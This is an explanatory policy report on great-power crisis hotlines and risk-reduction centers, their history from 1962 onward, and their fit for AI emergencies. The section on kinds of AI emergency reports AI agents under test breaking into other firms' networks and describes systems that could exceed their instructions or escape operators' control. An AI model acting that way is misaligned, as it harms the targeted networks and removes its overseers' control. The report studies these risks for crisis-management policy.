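# Crisis hotlines and risk-reduction centers between great powers as channels for AI emergencies

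## What a crisis channel does and what an AI emergency would ask of it

A crisis channel is a communication link that two rival governments set up in advance to keep an accident or a misread move from turning into a war between them. The best known is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, in service since 1963. The two governments later added offices that exchange routine notices about missiles, and the United States and China agreed on lines of their own. In September 2026 those two countries also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Equipment partly determines whether a warning about an AI system would arrive in time and whether the other government would believe it and act, but how governments behave when they need the line probably matters more.

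The idea grew out of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Messages between the two capitals took hours. According to Pulse's *The hotlines between governments in times of crisis*, one Soviet letter offering a way out reached the US ambassador in Moscow at 9:42 in the morning, Washington time, but didn't reach the State Department until after nine that evening. Some of the letters contradicted each other, and President Kennedy's advisers had to guess which one counted. *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020), Steven Miller's history of these links, describes the US working paper of December 1962 that led to the hotline. The paper focused on how easily each side misreads the other in a crisis and sees provocation where none was intended.

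### Hotlines, notification centers and scheduled meetings

A hotline is a standing direct link between two governments, reserved for urgent messages and kept ready at all hours. Crypto Museum's *Hotlines* notes that the Moscow–Washington hotline, officially the Direct Communications Link (DCL), began as a pair of teleprinters, machines that type out text sent over a wire. It has never been a red telephone. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbors, Israeli forces attacked a US intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. A US carrier sent aircraft toward the ship, and President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the planes were going to investigate. The hotline let Johnson write to Kosygin in his own words about something that was happening within the hour.

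Some hotlines connect ministries rather than leaders. The United States and China have a line between their presidents and another between their defense ministries, the Defense Telephone Link (DTL), agreed in 2008.

A notification center does more routine work. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union opened Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (NRRCs) in Washington and Moscow, with staff on duty around the clock. The centers exchange notifications, which are messages in an agreed format that report an event without opening a negotiation, and no president needs to be involved. Under a 1988 agreement, for example, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile and states the planned date, launch area and area of impact. The receiving duty officer can send an acknowledgment, which confirms that the message has arrived and commits the receiver to nothing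 further.

Hotlines and notification centers are confidence-building measures, which lower the risk of misreading without limiting anyone's weapons or capabilities. Many such measures need no special equipment. For example, the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea committed the US and Soviet governments to yearly meetings where naval officers reviewed the past year's dangerous encounters between ships and aircraft. The main practical difference between a scheduled meeting and a hotline is that the meeting can change how captains behave the following year but can't stop a collision that is about to happen.

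It is hard to establish how much good these arrangements have done, because nobody can know how the Cold War would have gone without them. In *To the Point of Failure* (2022), the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank that advocates better crisis links, credits hotlines, risk reduction centers and links between regional commanders with stabilizing relations between Washington and Moscow. Miller more cautiously calls a hotline "an insurance policy worth having", which is a claim about cost as much as results.

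### What governments use a crisis channel for

In the *Liberty* message, the US government explained its own actions. Soviet forces could see US aircraft moving and would have guessed at the motive if Washington had not stated it. Such an explanation is easy to send, and the recipient only has to refrain from assuming the worst.

Warning of an accident is harder, because the sender has to admit a failure, often before anyone knows what happened. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accidental, unauthorized or otherwise unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. Because the agreement covers unexplained incidents, the duty to warn applies even before the cause is known.

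The remaining job of a crisis channel is to carry requests for help or restraint. On the first morning of the 1967 war, Kosygin asked Johnson to use US influence on Israel to get a ceasefire. Such a request succeeds only if the other side acts on it, and the other side may want to know what it will get in return.

Real messages mix these purposes, and some serve none of them. Miller warns that states can also use a hotline to convey threats. In *Close Calls*, the communication scholars Taylor and Bean found several competing ideas of what "communication" means in how institutions talk about nuclear hotlines. So a government cannot take the purpose of a reassuring message for granted, especially since a rival with bad intentions would also have reason to sound reassuring.

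### Three kinds of AI emergency

In this report, an AI emergency is an event in which the behavior, theft or failure of an AI system threatens serious harm across a border and requires action within hours or days. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal by Karson and Koh from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, similarly defines an "AI incident" as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Both definitions exclude slow problems that can wait for a scheduled meeting, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance.

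One kind of emergency is a loss of control in which an AI system acts in another country's networks against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop it. This is no longer hypothetical on a small scale, since in 2026 AI agents under test at US companies broke into other firms' networks. The danger between governments lies in how the country under attack interprets the operation. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, whose proposals Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, argues that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall into someone else's hands, while the country under attack struggles to tell whether its rival ordered the operation. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University adds that the situation could escalate if one country's defensive AI responds automatically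 to suspicious activity and the other country mistakes the response for an attack, then retaliates before anyone has worked out what happened.

Jiang wants a military hotline for such cases, so that a government could tell its rival that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. These are nearly the categories of the 1971 agreement, but the receiver would find the message even harder to verify. A nuclear accident involves the sender's own weapon, usually on the sender's own territory or ship. An AI intrusion, however, happens inside the receiver's systems and looks the same whether or not anyone ordered it, so a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message.

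A second kind is the theft or misuse of a powerful model by a group that answers to no state. A thief would take the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough computing power can use to run the model. Copies can spread to servers in many countries within hours, so a government would mostly use the channel to ask for help finding them and shutting down the machines involved. Washington and Beijing have more obvious common ground here than in the first case, since the thieves could use the model against either of them. Karson and Koh would build their channel around such shared dangers and handle clearly hostile acts by a state elsewhere. But that division depends on who is responsible, and in the first hours nobody may know whether the thief is a criminal gang or an intelligence service. A government that sends a warning also reveals that a valuable model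 is loose, and its rival might want a copy.

In the third kind of emergency, an AI system in military use makes an error, people trust the output, and one state acts against another. It involves no escape or theft. The best-known example concerns a Chinese ship.

### The near-interception of a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 18, 2026) describes an intelligence report, circulated in the US military that spring during the war with Iran, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military was preparing to intercept the ship, with armed personnel getting ready to board and aircraft already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the report and found that its central finding came from a chatbot.

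*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made the finding look like any other. Officials called off the operation before any action at sea, and the ship sailed on, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

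The story is credible, but no government has confirmed it. CNN's named reporters relied on four unnamed sources, and other outlets retold the story without adding any witnesses. All four sources described the plan to intercept the ship, and two described the boarding party. The headline claim that the report "almost started a war" is one person's judgment, and a boarding might have led only to a furious diplomatic protest. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American forces in the region, did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). A Defense Department official told Ornedo (2026, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or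 alleged operational planning, which neither confirmed nor denied the story.

If the account is roughly right, it counts against putting much faith in hotlines. Until shortly before the planned boarding, the Americans in charge thought they were dealing with a smuggler and did not know they had an AI emergency. A message to Beijing at that stage would have passed on the chatbot's mistake as an accusation, and Beijing's denial would have sounded like a guilty government's. A channel becomes useful once somebody finds the error, or once shots have been fired and each side needs to hear what the other thought it was doing. A second look at the evidence by the US military prevented the boarding, but that check was not dependable. CNN's sources described no single standard for verifying AI-generated information and said that comparable errors had happened before.

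Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, argues that this kind of danger deserves some of the attention now given to AI systems that escape control, because it arose under direct human supervision and between nuclear powers. The other kinds can still matter, and they need different messages. "We have lost control of a system and it may be in your networks" calls for technical detail and fast help, while "we acted on a false report" calls for an apology and for forces to pull back.

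### The steps an alert has to pass

For a warning about any of these events to do some good, a whole chain of things has to go right:

1. Someone notices that something is wrong. It may be an engineer at a private company, a network administrator in the other country, or an officer who rereads a report.
2. That person, or the employer, tells the government.
3. The government decides to send a message, and settles how much to admit.
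4. The message travels.
5. The right person reads it, which means someone who understands it and can reach those in charge.
6. The people in charge believe it.
7. They act on it: they hold fire, shut down servers or recall the aircraft.

A hotline in the narrow sense transmits a message and, if both sides staff it with competent people, ensures that the message is read properly. Everything before that happens within the sending country, and for AI much of it happens inside companies. The delay in 1962 came largely from transmission, encryption and translation, so a direct link was an obvious remedy. In the ship episode, the delay came at the start, in noticing the problem, so a faster line would not have shortened it.

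IST found that many existing channels can fail for technical, diplomatic or policy reasons, and that the secure technology is often so old that senior leaders text each other on commercial messaging apps instead. Those apps may stop working in a crisis. Karson and Koh say that the people who answer the US–China lines lack the expertise to judge what a technical report about an AI system means, and that the two governments have no shared definitions to fall back on. A fixed form, like the ones the NRRCs use, would help with that, but it can also make a wrong finding look authoritative, as in the ship episode.

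The alert fails if any one of the seven steps fails, so modest weaknesses add up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each step succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others. The alert would then get through and lead to action a little under half the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). The steps are not really independent, because regular practice makes several of them more reliable at once and a political quarrel can weaken several at once. A government that is angry with its rival is less willing to send an alert, slower to answer one and quicker to suspect a trick.

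The same seven steps are the test for each of the channels described below, beginning with the oldest.

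## The Moscow–Washington hotline since 1963

### The slow letters of October 1962

During the Cuban crisis, a Soviet offer took most of a day to reach Washington. It was a letter of October 26, 1962, from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Staff at the US embassy in Moscow translated it, encrypted it and wired it home in a cable headed 7 p.m. Moscow time, a little over two hours after a messenger had delivered it. According to the copy in *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), the text went on to the White House at 9:15 p.m. Washington time, about eleven and a half hours after delivery. Encryption, transmission and decryption therefore seem to have taken far longer than translation.

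Communications were no better for Soviet diplomats in Washington. Anatoly Dobrynin, the ambassador, later recalled that his embassy sent its coded telegrams through Western Union, the commercial telegraph company. He said a messenger collected them, and the staff could only pray that he would go straight to the telegraph office without stopping to chat with a girl.

Both leaders began to work around these channels. Kennedy's answer left Washington by cable at 8:05 the next evening, and his staff also gave the text to the Soviet embassy and the press, as the heading of *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26* (1962) records. On October 28 Khrushchev announced over Radio Moscow that he would withdraw the missiles. Kennedy replied that afternoon, explaining in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*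 (1962) that he was answering the broadcast although the official text had not yet reached him. Radio was fast, but it made every offer public, and a leader can't easily change or withdraw a public offer.

### The 1963 agreement

American and Soviet negotiators signed the hotline memorandum in Geneva on June 20, 1963. The White House (1963) called it a limited but practical step that would help reduce the risk of war by accident or miscalculation. The very short *Memorandum of Understanding* (Federation of American Scientists, 1963) requires each government to keep its own end working at all times and to promptly deliver the other leader's messages to its own head of government, but it doesn't oblige either leader to answer.

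A technical annex covers the equipment. According to an official summary reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), a telegraph cable that could carry traffic in both directions at once ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, and a radio circuit through Tangier, Morocco, was the backup. The historian David Kahn, quoted by Det danske Fredsakademi, adds that the cable was for political messages, while the operators used the radio for their own service traffic. The signals crossed the Atlantic through the first transatlantic telephone cable, which dated from 1956, according to Maranzani, a writer for History.com. The line opened on August 30, 1963, ten weeks after the signing. Teletype was already old-fashioned by then, according to DW's *Ukraine war*.

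Each side writes in its own language, so Washington needed machines that printed Russian and Moscow needed machines that printed English. Each government supplied the other with four sets free of charge, along with a year's spare parts. The receiving government does the translating, so it can use linguists it trusts and check their work against the original.

Encryption was a more delicate problem because neither government wanted to show the other how it protected its secrets. The Soviet Union bought four encoding machines from the United States. These combined each character of a message with a character from a tape of random key, and a machine at the other end used an identical tape to reverse the process. Each country made the tapes for the messages it would send, and the other country's embassy collected copies and sent them home. The two governments could therefore read each other's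 hotline messages without learning anything about the ciphers the other used elsewhere.

The operators take turns sending a test message every hour, so they quickly notice a break in the line. The American terminal was in the Pentagon. Most accounts put the Soviet terminal in the Kremlin, but Maranzani reports persistent rumors that it was elsewhere in Moscow.

Text was easier to secure than speech, because until fairly recently engineers could not properly encrypt a telephone call. A written message also leaves time to consult advisers and gives both sides the same words on paper, whereas a leader on the telephone has to respond within seconds, through an interpreter, perhaps in anger. Text does lose tone of voice, which caused some confusion when the line finally came into use.

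### Broken cables and new equipment

The hotline's cable crossed half a dozen countries and was easy to damage. A bulldozer cut it near Copenhagen, and in 1965 a farmer in Finland plowed through it. To allow for such breaks, the annex had required equipment at both ends that could switch promptly to the radio circuit.

Miller lists three major upgrades. On September 30, 1971, the governments agreed to add satellite circuits, which came into service in January 1978. That took more than six years, compared with ten weeks for the original line. The annex to the 1971 agreement required the old circuits to stay open until the satellites worked and the responsible agencies on both sides agreed to close them. On July 17, 1984, the governments agreed to add fax, which was in place by 1986 and allowed the two sides to send maps and drawings. A dedicated computer network followed in 2007 and allowed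 email from January 1, 2008.

More circuits protect the hotline against accidental damage by farmers and bulldozers, but may not protect it in a war. Miller cites a Harvard group that warned in 1983 that the hotline might not survive anything beyond the most limited nuclear exchange, and the strategist Desmond Ball reached much the same view in 1991. The satellites made the hotline more dependable before a war but probably did little to help the two governments stop a war already under way.

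### June 1967: the first serious messages

For nearly four years, the leaders used the line only to exchange New Year's greetings, according to The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*, a web page with declassified messages. It stayed idle even in the tense weeks before June 5, 1967, when Israel attacked Egypt's air force and the Six-Day War began.

The Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* reprints the State Department's documents on the morning of the hotline's first crisis. At 7:57, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara telephoned President Johnson to say that the hotline was operating and that the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was "allegedly" at the other end. Kosygin had asked whether Johnson was in the room with the machine. Johnson said he could be there in ten minutes and asked what the Soviets would want him to do then. McNamara said he didn't know, although the machines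 had been ready since 1963.

In the recorded call, McNamara told Johnson that the Situation Room already had a connection to the line. This casts doubt on the well-known story that McNamara discovered the line ended at the Pentagon and had it extended to the White House, at least during the crisis.

The morning also allows an unusually direct comparison between the hotline and ordinary diplomacy. At 5:25, Secretary of State Dean Rusk sent a telegram for the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, through the US embassy in Moscow. The embassy's report of Gromyko's response reached the State Department at 9:34 and the White House at 9:55, four and a half hours after Rusk sent the telegram. At 8:15, while Johnson was on his way, his staff sent the same text over the hotline, and it reached the Soviet terminal by 8:33. Johnson's own first message left at 8:57 and arrived two minutes later.

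The American logs record when Moscow sent each message, when the Pentagon received it and when Johnson got it. The table lists these times, in Washington time, for eight of Kosygin's nine messages, using the Jewish Virtual Library's documents and the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*.

| Date | Sent from Moscow | Received in Washington | Reached Johnson | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
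| June 5 | 7:47 a.m. | 7:59 a.m. | 8:15 a.m. | 28 |
| June 6 | 6:07 p.m. | 6:10 p.m. | 6:15 p.m. | 8 |
| June 7 | 8:18 a.m. | 8:23 a.m. | 8:34 a.m. | 16 |
| June 8 | 9:48 a.m. | 10:15 a.m. | 10:31 a.m. | 43 |
| June 8 | 12:20 p.m. | 12:23 p.m. | 12:30 p.m. | 10 |
| June 10 | 8:48 a.m. | 8:52 a.m. | 9:05 a.m. | 17 |
| June 10 | 9:44 a.m. | 9:52 a.m. | 10:05 a.m. | 21 |
| June 10 | 11:31 a.m. | 11:34 a.m. | 11:43 a.m. | 12 |

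The recorded times aren't exact. McNamara was already paraphrasing the first message to Johnson two minutes before its official time of receipt. Still, half of these messages reached the president within 16 minutes, and even the slowest took 43, whereas Khrushchev's letter had taken more than eleven hours. In seven of the eight cases, translation and delivery inside Washington took longer than transmission from Moscow. Linguists first made a quick sight translation for Johnson and produced an official one later. On June 5, he had the first message nearly two hours before the official translation was ready.

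Outgoing messages were also delayed. McGeorge Bundy, whom Johnson had brought back to the White House for the crisis, remembered the drafting as "pretty frenetic, with drafts, redrafts, and more redrafts". On the evening of June 6, a message took 38 minutes to go out after Johnson approved it. The last message on June 10 took four minutes, so the staff evidently got faster with practice.

Small misunderstandings still occurred. The State Department's 1968 *Memorandum of Conversation* records the recollections of Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, who was in the Situation Room for some of these meetings. The American operators had apparently asked their Soviet counterparts how to address Kosygin and been told "Comrade Kosygin". The president addressed him that way, and the Soviets wondered whether he was mocking them. Dobrynin, who was at the Moscow end, guessed what had happened.

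A much more serious delay came on June 6. At about ten in the morning, Johnson proposed that both governments support a UN resolution for a ceasefire and a prompt withdrawal behind the old armistice lines. Kosygin took more than eight hours to reply. In the meantime, the Soviet representative at the United Nations, Nikolai Fedorenko, accepted a ceasefire without a withdrawal, which was worse for the Soviet Union's Arab allies. Thompson thought Washington would probably have accepted the version with withdrawal. He said the Soviets "suffered from a communications problem", which lay between Moscow and its diplomat in New York.

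A personal line also did not make the two leaders trust each other. In the same June 6 exchange, Johnson objected in *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* that Soviet press and radio were accusing the United States of taking part in the aggression. A partly censored note to Johnson on June 8 suggests that Soviet leaders didn't need to take his word, because they were watching American and British forces closely and knew that no American or British aircraft had joined the fighting.

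### The attack on the *Liberty*

Johnson's message about the *Liberty* is the standard example of a hotline working as intended. The documents largely support that reputation, but they also show that the message was late and incomplete. The Jewish Virtual Library has the relevant cables, and the times below are in Washington time.

At 8:52 on the morning of June 8, the ship reported that it was under attack. The commander of the US Sixth Fleet ordered armed aircraft to its defense. At 9:39 he authorized force, "including destruction as necessary", to protect the ship, but told his forces not to chase anyone toward land. The Americans did not yet know who was attacking.

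At 10:15 Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official, telephoned the Soviet chargé d'affaires in Washington to say that eight aircraft were flying to the ship only to investigate. At 10:40 the fleet ordered all strikes recalled. Minutes later, the Pentagon had a cable from Tel Aviv reporting that Israeli forces had attacked the ship by mistake and that Israel apologized. Johnson approved a hotline message at about 11:00. It left at 11:17 and arrived at 11:24.

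Johnson's hotline message arrived an hour after an ordinary telephone call to the Soviet embassy, although the chargé still had to get the news to Moscow. The message came some 44 minutes after the fleet had ordered the aircraft back. It could explain what Soviet commanders had already seen, but it would have come too late to stop them if they had been inclined to shoot at the planes or put their own forces on alert.

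Johnson also told Kosygin that investigation was the "sole purpose" of the flight and did not mention the orders to fight if necessary. His main point was true, since the United States was not entering the war. But even the most admired message in the hotline's history was incomplete, and the Soviets had no way of knowing what was missing.

Johnson had asked Kosygin to see that the "proper parties" were informed. At 12:20, less than an hour after the message reached Moscow, Kosygin replied that he had passed it to President Nasser of Egypt, whose forces were the most likely to mistake the planes for attackers. Kosygin mistook the vessel's name for a class of ship and called it a "Liberty type ship", which Kohler corrected by telephone. The error did no harm, but it shows how easily a detail can go wrong even in a short, friendly message.

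American officials were delighted with the exchange. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, told the president that it was one reason the link existed, and Thompson believed it had made a big impression on the Soviets. This enthusiasm seems to have led to an inaccurate account almost at once. On June 9, a witness told senators that the government had first used the hotline when it suspected an Egyptian attack and had then used it again to cancel that message, according to the transcript reprinted in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions*. The surviving texts contradict him. The first hotline message about the *Liberty* already blamed Israel, and the earlier warning had gone by telephone.

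The day's worst communications failure was entirely American. Nearly eleven hours before the attack, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had ordered the *Liberty* to stay 100 miles from the coast. The order never reached the ship, although the US government could get a message to the Kremlin in seven minutes.

### The threat of June 10

Two days later, as Israel advanced in Syria, a close Soviet ally, Kosygin used the line to threaten intervention. He wrote at 8:48 a.m. that unless Israel stopped within the next few hours, the Soviet Union would take independent steps, "including military", and that this might bring the United States and the Soviet Union into a clash and a "grave catastrophe".

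Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record* contains CIA Director Richard Helms's account of the meeting. Helms said that people in the Situation Room spoke in the lowest voices he had ever heard at a meeting of that kind. Thompson checked the Russian text to make sure it contained the word "military", whereas on a telephone call he would have had to rely on the interpreter.

Johnson's advisers worried that too polite an answer would look like backing down. He sent a calm one anyway, but he also approved McNamara's suggestion to turn the Sixth Fleet toward the eastern Mediterranean. Helms had pointed out that the Soviet submarines shadowing the fleet would report the change of course to Moscow immediately. Johnson could therefore keep his language mild and show his resolve by moving the fleet. Kosygin had reason to believe the signal because his own navy would report it.

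The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Kosygin wrote that the Israelis were advancing on Damascus and, according to Miller, complained that Johnson's information about the end of the fighting was "not borne out". The Americans suspected that Kosygin was right about the advance, and Helms tried to check through friendly governments that still had diplomats in Damascus. The dispute ended when Johnson's staff learned from a television broadcast of the Security Council that Israel had accepted the UN's ceasefire arrangements. Bundy included this in the next message, and the fighting stopped soon afterward.

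### Counting the messages, and the later crises

Johnson and Kosygin exchanged 20 messages between June 5 and June 10. The State Department's *Editorial Note* gives this total, and *Hot Line* lists nine from Moscow and eleven from Washington. JTA's *'Reader's Digest' Reports Kosygin Hot Line Pressure on Lbj During Six-day War* (1968) reported the magazine's claim that the leaders had used the line five times. The magazine may have been counting days, since the leaders sent messages on five of the war's six days. The figure of 20 is the best documented because it is based on the messages themselves. Neither government has published a complete list of uses since then, so any total for the hotline's lifetime is a guess.

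The evidence for later crises is much thinner. During the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, helped draft a hotline message that he said was meant "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. President Jimmy Carter claimed that the message he sent over the line after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 was the toughest of his presidency. Miller cites both as uses the hotline's creators did not have in mind.

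The Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, which histories of the hotline usually include, shows that leaders with a good direct line may still not use it. On October 24, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent Moscow's most alarming message of the war, a letter warning that he might act alone to enforce a ceasefire. Dobrynin read it to Kissinger over an ordinary telephone. By then the two men had a working relationship that hadn't existed in 1962, and calling was apparently quicker than using the hotline.

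### Did the hotline prevent escalation?

The documents don't establish that the hotline kept the superpowers out of a war in 1967. Nearly all of them are American, and their evidence of Soviet thinking comes mostly from Kosygin's messages and from remarks Dobrynin made to Thompson. They include no records of the meetings where Johnson's advisers drafted his messages. The governments also communicated in other ways throughout the week, such as through embassies, the United Nations and the movements of their fleets. The crisis of June 10 ended when Israel stopped fighting, and Miller notes that Israel had by then completed its capture of the Golan Heights. The crisis might have ended much the same way without the hotline.

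The hotline cut the time for a message between leaders from half a day to about 15 minutes. It let Johnson explain a military movement directly to Kosygin, whose reaction worried him most, and Kosygin acted on the explanation within the hour. Written messages also helped, because the Americans could check a dangerous phrase in the original before answering.

Miller, however, concludes that the line made the crisis worse at one critical moment in 1967, when it carried Kosygin's threat. He is right that the message raised the tension, but it is less clear that it raised the danger. Kosygin had set a deadline of a few hours. If his message had travelled as slowly as the 1962 cables, the deadline could have expired before Johnson read it. Because it arrived within minutes, Under Secretary of State Nicholas Katzenbach could leave the meeting early to press the Israeli ambassador for a ceasefire.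 But Kosygin might never have set such a short deadline without a fast line, because a quick channel shortens the time that leaders think they can reasonably give each other. The documents do not show which effect was larger.

The 1967 exchanges suggest that transmitting a warning about an AI system over the hotline would take less time than deciding what to say, getting approval and keeping one's own officials informed. Johnson and Kosygin could also check many of each other's statements against reports from their ships and intelligence services, which would rarely be possible with an AI intrusion. Because the hotline connects heads of government, a problem has to reach the top of one government before anyone can use the line to tell the other. The NRRCs' routine notices avoid this step.

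### The line in 2025 and 2026

Miller found in 2020 that the hotline had operated continuously since 1963. In November 2024, during the war in Ukraine, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed that a special secure line between the two presidents existed but said it was not then in use. That could mean only that nobody had sent anything over it lately. Presidents Trump and Putin had other ways to reach each other in 2025, when they spoke by telephone several times and met in Alaska. There is no confirmed public account of a crisis message over the hotline in 2025 or 2026. Neither government publishes its test results, so outsiders can't tell whether the line is working but unused or has fallen into disrepair.

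## The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers and routine notification

To use the hotline, a leader has to decide whether to write and what to say. From 1971 on, Washington and Moscow tried to make some of those decisions in advance by listing events each government would have to report. In 1988 they gave most of the reporting to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

### The 1971 duty to report an accident

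The two governments signed the agreement on nuclear accidents on September 30, 1971, the same day they agreed to add satellites to the hotline. It requires each government to warn the other of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The government that owns the weapon must also make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it. A separate article commits both sides to maintain their safeguards against such incidents.

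This wording would need very little change to cover an AI system. A malfunction is an accident, and a thief or rogue employee who runs a stolen model is acting without authorization. A system that exceeds its instructions is arguably "unauthorized" too. Almost any intrusion is "unexplained" in its first hours. The duty to render the weapon harmless would become a duty to shut the system down, and the other government would probably want to hear about the shutdown more than anything else.

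The comparison is weaker on ownership and on the threshold for reporting. The 1971 text assumes that every weapon belongs to one of the two governments. If copies of a stolen model are running on rented servers in five countries, it isn't clear who must warn whom or who can shut the copies down. A possible nuclear detonation is also a rare and fairly clear trigger, whereas AI agents turned up where they shouldn't have been several times in 2026. No government would want to report every such case to a rival, so somebody would have to decide which were serious enough. Under the 1971 agreement, the sender makes that judgment alone, so a government that would rather keep quiet can conclude that its accident created no risk of war.

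### A smaller office than the senators wanted

Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, trace the centers to a working group under US Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner. In 1983, the group proposed a round-the-clock watch on events that might lead to a nuclear incident. Staff at the centers would also have stayed in close contact during an act of nuclear terrorism, and the two sides would have used the centers to discuss their nuclear doctrines and forces.

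Events that autumn made the proposal look timely. On September 1 Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner. On September 26 the Soviet early-warning system gave a false warning of five American missiles, and a colonel, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to raise the alert. In November the Soviet Union increased its combat readiness because it thought a NATO exercise might be preparation for a real strike.

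President Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed in November 1985 to have experts study the idea of risk reduction centers. According to the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, the formal negotiations took three days, one in January 1987 and two in May. The foreign ministers signed the agreement on September 15, 1987, and the centers opened on April 1, 1988. In remarks held by the Reagan Library (1987), Reagan called the link the first new direct channel between the capitals since the hotline.

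The new offices were much more modest than the senators had proposed. They exchange the messages that agreements require and, according to the State Department, have no role in managing crises. Some American commentators suspected the Reagan administration of shrinking the plan to limit Congress's influence. But according to CIA reports from the talks, which Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite, the American delegation proposed extra tasks, such as notices of military exercises, while the Soviet delegation insisted on strictly nuclear business. A 1987 National Academy of Sciences report concluded that such centers might work better for avoiding crises than for handling them.

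The agreement's first protocol lists the messages that must go through the centers. It includes the notices of missile launches from the 1971 agreement but omits that agreement's accident warning, so the centers have never been required to carry the message that most resembles an AI alert. Either side may still send an accident warning through the centers, because the protocol allows additional messages "as a display of good will", or it could use the hotline.

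### Staff, languages and machines

The American center is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defense. Each government decides how to staff its own. Reagan's 1988 directive (Reagan Library 1988) put an official of assistant secretary rank in charge of the American center and had the State Department provide the 24-hour watch. The Pentagon supplied a military officer as deputy to the staff director. Karson and Koh note that this deputy has traditionally come from the Air Force. When Moscow gives notice of a launch, the ministry that controls the missiles therefore sends it to American diplomats, who have to pass it to the military.

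The second protocol describes the equipment. Two satellite circuits, one on the Western Intelsat system and one on the Soviet Statsionar system, connected a pair of identical fax machines at 4,800 bits per second, so a page took roughly a minute. The engineers copied the hotline wherever they could, using the same type of equipment and much the same encryption, although the random key came on floppy disks instead of paper tape. As on the hotline, each side writes in its own language and the receiving center translates. The governments planned to replace the fax machines with a system for scanned files by late 1995.

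Alongside the fax, the operators had an orderwire, a typed connection between them with its own keyboards, screens and printer. They used it to coordinate each transmission before sending a message. The protocol didn't require a formal acknowledgment of receipt, but an operator could use the orderwire to confirm that every page had arrived and was legible, and the printer kept a record of the exchange.

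### One launch notice from draft to receipt

The launch notification agreement of May 1988 closed several gaps in earlier agreements. According to the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*, the 1971 agreement required notice only of missiles that would fly beyond the launching country's territory toward the other side. The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea added public warnings to pilots and sailors, but these had to announce only a dangerous area, without mentioning a missile. A government could still test a missile within its own borders without telling anyone. In 1982, Reagan proposed notice of every long-range launch, and the idea remained part of the larger arms talks for six years. In May 1988 the Americans suggested making it a separate agreement, and the two foreign ministers signed it later that month.

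Suppose that the Russian navy plans to test a missile from a submarine on a Thursday. The steps are roughly these:

1. Someone in the Russian military fills in an agreed form with the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. For a submarine, the launch area can be as vague as a named sea or one quarter of an ocean, so the notice doesn't give away the boat's position. The impact area needs coordinates, either for the corners of a zone or for the center of a circle with a stated radius, but Russia chooses how large to make it.
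2. The form goes to the Moscow center, which is in the same ministry. It has to reach Washington at least 24 hours before the launch.
3. The Moscow operator contacts the Washington operator over the orderwire, then encrypts the notice and sends it in Russian.
4. The staff in Washington translate it immediately and pass it to the agencies that need it.
5. When American sensors pick up a launch, the people watching can compare it with the notice.

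Individual messages don't need a senior official's approval. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe such notices as essentially preauthorized, because the two governments agreed years earlier to send them and decided what they would contain. This avoids the drafting and redrafting in the White House that was the slowest part of the 1967 exchanges.

A notice remains valid for four days, counting from the launch date it gives, and Russia doesn't have to report a cancellation, or a postponement within those four days. If the announced day passes without a launch, Washington can't tell whether the test was delayed or cancelled. The notice only has to keep a test from coming as a surprise, which takes far less information than explaining an accident would.

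### The traffic in numbers

The American center exchanged 1,800 messages with Moscow in its first year and by its tenth anniversary had handled 15,000 in support of nearly 20 agreements. The two countries later exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under a single treaty, New START, which they signed in 2010 to limit long-range nuclear weapons.

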